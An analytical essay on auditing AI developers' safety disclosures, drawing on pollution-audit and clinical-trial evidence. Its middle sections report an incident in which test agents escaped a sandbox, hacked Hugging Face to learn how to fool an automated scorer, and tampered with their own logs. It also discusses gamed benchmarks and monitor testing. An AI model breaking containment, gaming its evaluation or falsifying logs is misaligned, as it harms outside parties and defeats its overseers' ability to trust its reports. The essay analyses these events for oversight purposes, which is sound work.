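Pollution regulators have been sending private auditors into factories for decades, and the best evidence on whether that works comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there had to choose and pay an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants to test the effect of changing this arrangement.

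About half of the plants, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers made several changes:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant couldn't pick a lenient one.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, at the same plants and for the same pollutants. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
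4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

The old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but when the engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

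Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. Their skill and equipment were the same in both, so the incentives must have made the difference. But the experiment tested the changes mainly as a package, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

Neither AI company's assessors are randomly assigned. OpenAI picked its four assessors and approves Transluce's individual staff. There may be too few qualified evaluators to choose them any other way, and METR is already working inside both companies. The evaluators are also close to the people they assess. Gyges quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Goodfire reportedly turned down a takeover by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's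 assessment looks a lot like contract work.

Payment is less of a problem than it was in Gujarat, at least at Transluce. The forum's letter proposes going further by barring any reward that depends on the findings and arranging funding that would continue after an unflattering report. But an evaluator can need access as much as an auditor needs fees. Transluce hopes for a broader assessment next year, and OpenAI will decide whether it happens, which puts Transluce in a position like that of a Gujarat auditor who wanted to be hired again.

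METR hasn't behaved like those auditors so far. It said publicly that Anthropic's February evidence was inadequate and that Anthropic might have crossed its own threshold by July, and Anthropic still expanded METR's access in between. This is reassuring about METR's willingness to publish bad news, but it doesn't show how much bad news METR missed or chose not to pursue.

### Finding a second reading

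The Gujarat researchers could check their auditors' readings because an engineer could return to the same chimney and measure again. The second reading gave them the true value, or close to it, and the auditors' bonus for accuracy depended on it. Checking assessors inside AI companies would require an equivalent second measurement.

The most direct equivalent of outside measurement is for a second assessor to repeat the first one's tests. In one respect this should work better than repeating measurements at a chimney, because a company can save an exact copy of a model, while a factory may burn different fuel the following week. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told reporters that repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. But results depend so much on the set-up that a gap between two teams' scores would be a reason to compare methods and would rarely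 prove dishonesty.

The four assessors at OpenAI mostly look at different things, so they can't yet check each other's work. METR and Apollo could examine the same sample of transcripts, without seeing each other's conclusions, at relatively little cost. The forum's letter asks companies to let evaluators report where their conclusions differ, which would make such a comparison public.

A second assessor could also reread transcripts from the raw logs that the first had passed as harmless. If the first assessor had wrongly passed 2% of them, a random sample of 200 would have a 98% chance of containing at least one mistake. Rare events require much larger samples. The severe incidents that Anthropic found in July occurred about once in 47,000 transcripts, so a second assessor would have to reread about 141,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Back-checks in Gujarat did not need such large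 samples because more than half the plants were over the limit.

Planting examples may work better for rare misbehaviour. Someone independent could add 50 transcripts of known misconduct to the logs and count how many the assessor or the company's monitor finds. If it finds 45, it probably catches about 90% of similar cases. This comes closest to Gujarat's second reading, because the right answer is known in advance. But real misconduct may not look like the planted kind. METR has already run a related exercise with OpenAI to stress-test the company's monitoring, and the two have provisionally agreed to do another.

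All of these methods can confirm a misleading result. Cotra points out that developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but that outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them. If it did, two assessors could run the same test, get the same reassuring score, and both be wrong about the danger. Repeating a particulate measurement doesn't have this problem, because the law limits the particulates themselves.

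Selective disclosure is easier for a second assessor to check than danger is, because it concerns what the company knew and what it published. There is a definite answer to whether Anthropic's private estimate was just under two, and to whether a developer ran a particular test before it wrote a system card. With access to dated records, the assessor could check a random sample of such facts without having to determine how dangerous the model is. The assessor would need the complete records, including any the company had overlooked, such as the January transcripts that Anthropic's first search missed.

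## Harms that have not happened yet, or that happen before release

Dated records can show whether a developer ran a test before it published a system card, but not whether it was right to call the risk of a catastrophe low. When a steelmaker reports 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, it has already emitted the gas, so the figure is right or wrong when it is published. A developer that describes the risk from its new model as low is making a forecast, often about something that has never happened.

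A model can also do harm during testing or internal deployment, before any system card is due. That harm has already happened, but people outside the company may not know which model caused it, or even that a model was involved.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a developer claims that its models have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, but the true chance is 1%. The chance of ten years passing without a catastrophe would be about 90% (0.99^10), compared with 99% if the claim were true. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence for the claim.

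| Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Probability of ten quiet years | Quiet years needed to make such a record less than 5% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | about 3,000 |

Someone who initially thinks an annual catastrophe risk of 1% is as likely as one of 0.1% should still give the higher figure a 48% chance after ten years without a catastrophe. Pooling the records of several developers helps somewhat, but five developers that each ran a 1% annual risk would still all avoid a catastrophe for ten years about 61% of the time. The models also keep changing, and a good record with weaker models is poor evidence about stronger ones.

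A careless developer can therefore keep a good reputation for a long time. A catastrophe would be strong evidence that the developer was careless, because a catastrophe within a decade is nearly ten times as likely at the higher risk as at the lower. But customers and regulators would get that evidence too late to prevent the harm.

Penalties have a similar problem. In Lyon and Maxwell's greenwash model, all results eventually become public. But a developer might hide a worrying result that only a catastrophe would expose. If the yearly chance of that catastrophe is 1%, the probability of exposure within ten years is 9.6%. The company with a reputation (r) of 0.6 and an informed probability (θ) of 0.5 always hides a failure while the expected penalty is below 0.43 times the difference in value between a success and a failure. To change that, the penalty itself would have to exceed about 4.5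 times that difference, or 43 times if the yearly chance is 0.1%.

A catastrophe might well lead to damages on that scale. But a company can't pay more than it owns, its managers may give little weight to damages they would face only years later, and the disaster alone wouldn't show what the managers had known.

### Forecasts that outsiders can check early

Environmental claims can be forecasts too. If a company promises net-zero emissions by 2050, nobody can be certain for decades whether it will keep the promise. An oil company that calls a major spill unlikely has the same advantage as an AI developer, because at a 1% yearly risk it will probably go ten years without one.

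Outsiders can often test environmental forecasts before the final outcome. A company that emitted 10 million tonnes in 2020 and plans to reach zero in a straight line by 2050 should emit about 6.7 million in 2030, so it is behind if it emits 9 million. Spill risk is easier to estimate when there are many similar ships. If 5,000 tankers each had a 1% yearly chance of a spill, about 50 would spill oil every year, and insurers would soon know the rate. Only about a dozen AI developers have published safety frameworks, and there is no history of AI catastrophes to estimate a rate from.

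Outsiders can already check the part of an AI forecast that depends on what the model can do today. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute could use the simulated network Zero Energy to test whether a model can break into a well-defended network, without waiting for a real attack. If a model repeatedly fails at a dangerous task even with expert help and its safeguards off, that is good evidence that it can't do much harm in that way. Forecasts matter much more when the model can do the task and the developer argues that it won't try or that the safeguards will hold. More safety claims take this form as models become more capable.

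A vague threshold can leave people disputing whether a model already has a dangerous capability. OpenAI's safety framework has a "critical" level for cybersecurity, and the company promises to halt further development of a model that reaches it until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that several safety experts argued OpenAI's models had reached this level after they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. One of the experts, Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, conceded that the wording left room for doubt, because it refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones used in the attack might not qualify. OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether the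 models met the standard. Better tests would help settle such disputes only if the company also said exactly what result would count.

### Who knew what about the Hugging Face attack

The attack happened while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards deliberately off. The models ran as agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, but they reached the internet and then Hugging Face's systems. One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, is public. The one mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so a rule requiring a system card at release would never have applied to it.

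OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives most of these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this |
| 27 June | A security monitor raised an alert about agents in the research network | OpenAI's on-call staff, who advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI's responders, who took it offline |
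| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face detected an intruder, but OpenAI was unaware |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | The public, but without the source |
| 20 July | The two companies compared what they had found | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were involved | The public |
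| 26 August | OpenAI described the earlier warning signs | The public |

In the greenwash model, a company is one manager who either knows a result or doesn't. OpenAI in early July was harder to classify. One team had seen agents on the internet in May, and other staff had responded to alerts in June and July. Yet OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another. An auditor who wants to show that a company concealed something has to decide whose knowledge counts. If only senior managers' knowledge counts, a company has a reason to keep bad news from them.

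OpenAI acknowledged in August that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

The order of the disclosures fits the idea that companies are more candid when they expect to be exposed. OpenAI announced its models' role within about a day of making the connection, when Hugging Face already knew of it and silence would have been very risky. The May and June warnings, which were in OpenAI's own records, came out five weeks later. This is weak evidence that OpenAI deliberately withheld them, because it had described its July findings as preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, and the investigation may have needed the time.

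Hugging Face, the victim, was also quicker than OpenAI to publish details. In late July, it released a 23-page account while OpenAI offered seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI's August report was 37 pages long but left out the instructions the company had given the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

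### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, another research group, to review the agents' behaviour. The two groups read about 1,300 agent transcripts and published a 91-page report that gave a different motive for the attack. OpenAI had described the models as trying to steal the answers to their test. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents already knew how to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to convince the automated scorer that they had obtained them legitimately. The agents also tampered with logs of their own actions. Of the 1,200 agents that METR and Redwood found exchanging messages, about 700 joined the attack.

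An attempt to hide cheating is more worrying than a search for answers because it suggests that other test results could also be false. Without the transcripts, nobody could have established from the damage at Hugging Face that the motive was to hide cheating.

At OpenAI's request, the reviewers agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded, according to Mission Local. Mission Local gives their period of study as 26 June to 13 July, while Forlini gives 7 to 13 July. Neither period includes May, when an internal team first saw agents on the internet. The review therefore provides good evidence about what the agents did, but little about whether OpenAI acted on what it knew.

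### Outsiders saw the damage but not the source

Hugging Face detected the attack through its own monitoring, and its staff used an AI model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. By the time OpenAI got in touch about its findings, Hugging Face had already contained the attack, according to Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*. People outside the developer could see the effect of a model's behaviour, as they can sometimes see the effect of a pollutant.

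The source was much harder to identify. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but that the company didn't know which model powered it. It could have been a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight model running on someone's own computers. Neither would have clearly suggested a developer's internal test.

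OpenAI didn't know about its own role in the breach either. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, while investigating a separate alert, it found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. It learned of its role when it heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Willison (2026) highlights this detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Both companies had also found the same outside account in their investigations.

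In practice, attribution depended on the developer, OpenAI. Hugging Face's evidence included the name of an OpenAI server, so its investigators might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI without a call from the company. They would still have had to show that the attack came from OpenAI's own test and not from someone who had broken into OpenAI. A smaller victim with worse records might never have traced the attack to OpenAI.

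Outsiders have exposed at least one other case. Mission Local describes a Reuters investigation that linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents took over a German website. Journalists can sometimes link an incident to a company, but in this case it took them months.

OpenAI's announcement also prompted the search that uncovered Anthropic's incidents, so publicity about one developer helped another learn about its own models. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned that silence from Meta and several other developers didn't mean they had nothing to report. Meta has since disclosed that its models hacked real systems during testing.

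### Why California's reporting rule did not apply

SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the office, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

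Snow gives no reason in the quoted remark, but the law's definitions contain one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) lists two kinds of reportable incident that might seem to fit: the materialization of a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither company reported any injuries or anything close to that much damage.

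KQED also gives a less clear-cut reason, that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion belongs to a separate category of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It covers evaluations designed to bring out that deception, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Since the agents falsified logs, a regulator could have argued that the exclusion didn't apply, but would also have had to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

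A lower reporting threshold might not have warned Hugging Face in time. The reports go to the state, not the public, and the 15-day deadline after the 27 June alert would have fallen on 12 July, during the attack. A report on the events of 26 May would have been due by 10 June, early enough to help, but only if the rule covered unauthorized internet access that had not yet hurt anyone and staff recognized the access as reportable.

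State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. Wiener believes the stricter bill would have covered the attack. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill but have since called for strengthening SB 53, according to Mission Local.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI without relying on the reporting threshold. He alleges that OpenAI's testing created a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the public, and that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about its safeguards (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Bonta wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices in question (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes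 after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

OpenAI told Boone that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

The claim about misleading statements comes closest to penalizing selective disclosure. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company", as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If the case goes far enough for the court to order fuller disclosure, the state could obtain the dated internal records needed to show what OpenAI knew and when. Lawsuits against DuPont eventually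 brought out records of this kind.

Those records could also improve forecasts. The California Attorney General says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about what happened. The count alone is weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe. If each of 80 incidents had a 1% chance of becoming one, there would still be about a 45% chance that none did. To estimate the danger better, outsiders would need to know how far the agents got in each incident and whether a safeguard or luck stopped them.

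## Detecting omissions without an agreed list of evaluations

The count of 80 incidents at least lets California's attorney general see that OpenAI's account of them has gaps. A system card has no such total, so if it reports eight evaluations, readers don't know whether the developer ran more, or how many it should have run.

In the environmental study, Trucost listed the relevant pollutants for every company and priced the damage from each pollutant. The selective disclosure score (the share of indicators a company reports minus the share of damage those indicators cover) needs both the list and the prices. Nobody has produced an accepted equivalent for AI, and the same card can score as selective under one reasonable list but not under another.

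### One card, two verdicts

Suppose a system card reports eight results, covering refusals of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards), bias, privacy, false statements, child safety, flattery of the user, and resistance to instructions hidden in web pages.

One reviewer worries mainly about catastrophes and compares the card with a list of ten tests. The reviewer gives 5% of the weight to each of the eight tests the card reports, 35% to help with biological weapons, and 25% to hacking. The card omits the last two. It therefore reports 80% of the tests but only 40% of the weight, so its score is 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4, which is worse than the score of the railway that left out five pollutants.

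Another reviewer cares more about what happens to ordinary users and has a list of sixteen tests. This reviewer gives the eight reported tests a weight of 7.5% each and the other eight, which include tests for weapons and hacking, 5% each. The score is now 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, the same as the average company's score in the environmental study.

| List used to judge the card | Tests on the list | Share reported | Weight covered | Score |
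|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer's | 10 | 0.8 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Second reviewer's | 16 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| First reviewer's, plus ten trivial tests the card omits | 20 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| First reviewer's, with equal weights | 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The score is positive when the reported tests have a lower average weight than all the tests on the list. The reported tests average 5% on the first list, compared with 10% for all tests, and 7.5% on the second, compared with 6.25%.

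The third row shows how a developer that helped draft the list could exploit this. Adding ten trivial tests with no weight would lower the share reported without changing the weight covered, so the card would look balanced while still omitting weapons and hacking. The last row matters for existing transparency indices. If every item counts equally, the two ratios are always the same and the score is always zero, so an unweighted checklist can show how much a developer reports but not whether it favours the milder items.

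### Why nobody has settled the list

A tonne of arsenic is the same measure of a company's pollution every year, but safety tests become less informative as they age. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) updates the prompts of a 2024 safety test and compares 14 models on both versions. Scores range from 0 for full compliance with harmful requests to 1 for refusal. The models scored 0.06 lower on average with the new prompts, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.20 lower. A developer that reported only its score on the old version would be publishing an accurate but flattering figure.

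GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00. On the new version of the test, this was only because a filter blocked every prompt before it reached the model. Such a score reflects well on the filter, but it doesn't show whether the model would have refused the prompts itself. A useful list of evaluations would have to specify the version of the test and whether the filter was on.

Models also differ in which tests apply to them. A test of how an AI agent uses tools is irrelevant to a model that can't use any. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety tests on up to 22 models and got scores for 19 on AgentHarm, which needs a model that can use tools.

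The weights are even harder to set, because the harms have no agreed price. To weight help with biological weapons, someone would have to multiply the cost of an epidemic by the chance that the model causes one. Estimates of that chance can differ by a factor of ten or more without any event showing which is closer.

Some safety tests may also not measure safety at all. Ren and colleagues examined this in a 2024 paper titled *Safetywashing*, like Scholl's forum post. They used a statistical method to reduce the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning, to one capability score per model, which captured about 71% of the variation. They then checked whether each safety test ranked the models in the same order as this score did. For comparison, they note that the mathematics sections of the two main US college entrance exams correlate at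 about 0.82.

Scores on around half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which people had treated as a measure of alignment with human preferences. Resistance to jailbreaks did not rise with capability, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.43. Safety scores on tests of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks fell sharply as capability rose, with correlations from −0.81 to −0.88, because more capable models know more.

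Those figures suggest that a developer could easily disclose selectively by reporting tests like MT-Bench and leaving out tests of weapons knowledge. Each larger model would then appear safer than the last, even if the developer had done no safety work, and every number in the card would be correct.

The models in that paper are old now, and later results are more mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily AI agents turn to dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general quality. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation can depend on the scoring formula. In R-Judge, one of their tests, a model labels 571 records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. The official score correlated at 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly labelled safe correlated at only 0.16.

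Another weakness of the official score is that always answering "unsafe" beats five of the 21 real models. The score combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are right with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" is right 52.7% of the time and catches every unsafe record, which gives it a score of 0.69.

One agent-safety test also cannot replace another. Across the 18 models with results on three of the tests, Llama-3.1-8B ranked first on AgentHarm and last at recognizing harmless records. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a small model may look safe because it is too weak to finish. Meta could have truthfully advertised the first result and omitted the second. Whether that omission would be selective depends on whether the second test belongs on the list of evaluations.

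### Three attempts to supply a list

The AI Transparency Atlas, by Mamirov and colleagues, scored the documentation of 50 models. They started from what developers already write. In 100 model cards from Hugging Face, they found 947 different section names, 97 of which were used for information about how to use a model. More than 90% of the cards described the model's architecture, but only about 65% addressed safety evaluation, often without depth.

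The paper then sets out its own weighted list, using European Union rules and a Stanford index as starting points. This list is the closest equivalent to Trucost's weights, but its weights depend heavily on judgment. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk gets 5 points out of 100, while hallucinations (confident false statements) and the model's architecture get 4 each. A list based on expected damage would be unlikely to give them such similar weights. The paper also reports 23 subsections, but its table has 36.

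The largest gap was in deception, where the 50 models lost 148 of a possible 200 points (4 per model). But the Atlas gives credit for detailed documentation of a topic, so a developer that ran five tests for deception and described the best one at length could get full marks.

Stanford's *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering both the company and its model, from the water used in training to protection for whistleblowers. Five indicators concern risks and five concern safeguards in the model. A company can earn one of the points by evaluating risks before release and publishing the results on release, without revealing how many other tests it ran.

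The Index weights all indicators equally, so any selective disclosure score calculated from it is always zero. It is better at showing what developers as a group don't disclose. No developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which readers need to know before they trust a high test score.

The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, partly because some companies had become much more secretive. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74%. The researchers had also rewritten the indicators, made several of them stricter, and added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without those four, the average would have been about 49.

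xAI, one of the two companies that scored 14, got about 80% in the Atlas the same month, so the problem with the invented system card also arises with a real company. The comparison isn't exact, because Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scored Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues looked at newer documents, including those for Grok 4.1. Still, better documentation for one model is unlikely to explain most of the gap. The Index gives 34 of its 100 points to data, computing power and other resources used in training, while the Atlas gives 45 to critical risks and safety evaluation.

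*Evaluation Cards* gathers published results from any source, without choosing what developers ought to report. Its database has about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). Of these results, 96.5% lack at least one basic setting another team would need to repeat the test. Where developers and outsiders had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, the developers supplied none of those settings and the outsiders supplied about 17%.

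For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in about half of cases.

The database would be a poor list of everything a developer might have reported. Its 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks make about 3.7 million possible pairings, and it has results for 1.4% of them. Most of the other 98.6% are tests that nobody had any reason to run, and a test that a developer ran and hid would look the same in the database.

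*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models and found that a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much its card covered safety and governance. Who made the model mattered far more. This bears directly on the claim that scrutiny leads to more candid disclosure, but it doesn't refute the environmental result, because downloads are an imperfect proxy for scrutiny and the researchers measured coverage by counting keywords. Still, the finding gives no evidence that developers document a model more fully because more people use it.

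### When the whole card is missing

In 2025, critics caught several omissions without any list of tests, because the developer had released a model with no card at all.

| Model | Release in 2025 | System card |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | 25 February |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August |

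Anyone could check these cases by comparing the models' release dates with the dates their cards were published. The card was the only item to check for, and the industry had largely agreed to provide one by publishing cards for earlier models. Journalists and rival researchers complained publicly about Google and xAI, and both companies published cards within six weeks of release. This is consistent with public pressure having worked, though either company may have planned to publish anyway.

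Even a list of one item was open to dispute. Google described its release as experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 would not get its own card because it was not a frontier model. Both defences concerned which releases need a card. Once Google's card appeared, critics complained that it had too little detail, so what a card should contain was also in dispute.

The selective disclosure score would have missed all four cases, since a company that reports nothing scores zero. Missing cards are the easiest omissions to see and probably among the less worrying, because readers won't mistake them for good ones. A card that looks complete but omits two important tests is more likely to mislead.

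### What a blank can mean

Suppose reviewers did agree that every card should report a test of whether the model can help with biological weapons, and one card doesn't mention such a test. The developer may never have run it, may have run it and disliked the result, or may have thought the result too dangerous to publish.

A missing evaluation result may mean that the developer didn't run the test, withheld a worrying result, or withheld a reassuring one for security reasons. These explanations call for different responses, but readers can't tell from the blank which is right. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, developers tested 600. They withheld all 180 worrying results and, for security reasons, a fifth (84) of the 420 reassuring ones. That leaves 664 blanks, of which 180 (27%) are worrying results. If readers know that the developer ran the test, the share rises to 180 of 264, or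 68%. If they also know that security was not the reason, it is 100%, as the unravelling argument predicts.

Security is sometimes a good reason to leave details out of a system card. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are not publishing their methods. Including those methods in a system card could help people break cryptography that is still in use.

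Anthropic had been more open in July, when it had less reason for secrecy. Its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Anthropic's stated reason for its secrecy in December is more believable because it published the harmless findings and withheld the harmful ones.

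The December statement also left out details, but outsiders know that a finding exists, roughly what it concerns, who has seen it and why the details are missing. That is much better than silence. However, Anthropic and OpenAI are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. The dates may reveal something about how the models did it, but outsiders would need them to check the companies' statement that they told the government "promptly".

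As with Anthropic's redactions of METR's report, a missing result is often both bad news and dangerous to publish. A finding that a model can break important codes, or help someone make a pathogen, is dangerous to publish because it is bad news. Any sensible set of weights would rank such findings highest, so a general exemption for dangerous information would remove the results that matter most.

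Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and researchers, observes in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly have developers share information privately. Officials may therefore have already read information that is missing from a public card. That could deter omission if the officials act on it, but the public still can't tell whether the missing information was disclosed privately or not at all.

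US chemical plants present the same conflict, and the government has had a compromise in place since 2000. Plants that hold large amounts of dangerous substances must work out how far a worst-case release could spread. People who live nearby would want to know this, and so would a terrorist choosing a target. EPA's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000) sets out the rule that restricted public access to these scenarios, following a 1999 law.

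The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, lists the parts of a scenario that EPA may put on the internet, such as the concentration of the chemical and the duration of the release. It also provides for an indicator that lets people ask about a particular address without seeing the full scenario. To see the rest, they have to visit a federal reading room. According to a 2017 copy of EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)*, visitors could take notes but not make photocopies, and could see the files of up to ten plants a month. EPA still makes the scenarios available in these rooms.

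So a resident can check a nearby plant, but someone trying to copy the whole national collection, which covers roughly 12,000 plants, would need about a century. AI has no exact counterpart to the local resident, but vetted researchers could read sensitive results in a similar way. The standard form would transfer best. Every covered plant has to prepare a worst-case scenario, and the government decides which parts stay offline. Readers therefore can't infer anything bad about a particular plant from a part that is missing online, and the plant can't create such a gap by declining to do the analysis.

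### How medicine made omissions countable

Medical researchers also had to detect missing results without knowing how many there should have been. Their best-known success relied on a list someone else kept for another purpose.

Drug companies that want to sell a medicine in the United States must register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and submit the results, whether or not they publish them. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) took the FDA's records of 74 trials of twelve antidepressants and searched medical journals for each trial.

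| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 (94%) appeared to favour the drug being tested, compared with 51% of the trials in the FDA's records. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did.

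Turner and colleagues showed selective publication without using damage weights, by comparing how often good and bad trial results were published. The rates were 97% for good results and 8% for bad ones, counting only results that were described honestly. AI researchers could use the same measure and avoid arguing over how to weigh hallucinations against biological weapons. They would still need the full list of tests and someone who had seen the unpublished results. The study also couldn't determine whether the bad trials were missing because companies hadn't submitted them or because journals had rejected them.

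Public registration of trials spread after medical journals began in 2005 to require it for publication. Researchers now describe a trial and its main outcome before they enrol the first patient. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at large US government-funded trials on heart disease. Before 2000, 17 out of 30 found a significant benefit. Afterwards, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, 2 out of 25 did. Other things also changed over those decades, but a drop that large suggests that some earlier successes came from choosing the outcome after seeing the data.

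Registering a trial doesn't guarantee that its results appear. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that US law required to report results. Only 41% reported within the one-year deadline, and 64% had reported at all. But the researchers could calculate those percentages and name the missing trials because the trials were registered.

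Suppose a developer registered twelve evaluations before it finished training a model, and its system card reported eight. Readers would know which four were missing and that the developer had thought of them. The developer would then have to say whether it had cancelled those tests or withheld the results. For sensitive subjects, the developer could give the plan to a trusted outsider and publish only the number of tests.

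Registration would also stop developers from changing the threshold for danger once they knew the score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they had registered that interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. If a developer had registered 60% on a laboratory test as the threshold, it couldn't raise the threshold to 70% after its model scored 65%.

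Hardly anyone registers evaluation plans yet. *Evaluation Cards* has a field for a link to a registered plan, and across its 635 benchmarks, that field is filled in 0.0% of the time. Its software may have missed a few plans, but probably not many.

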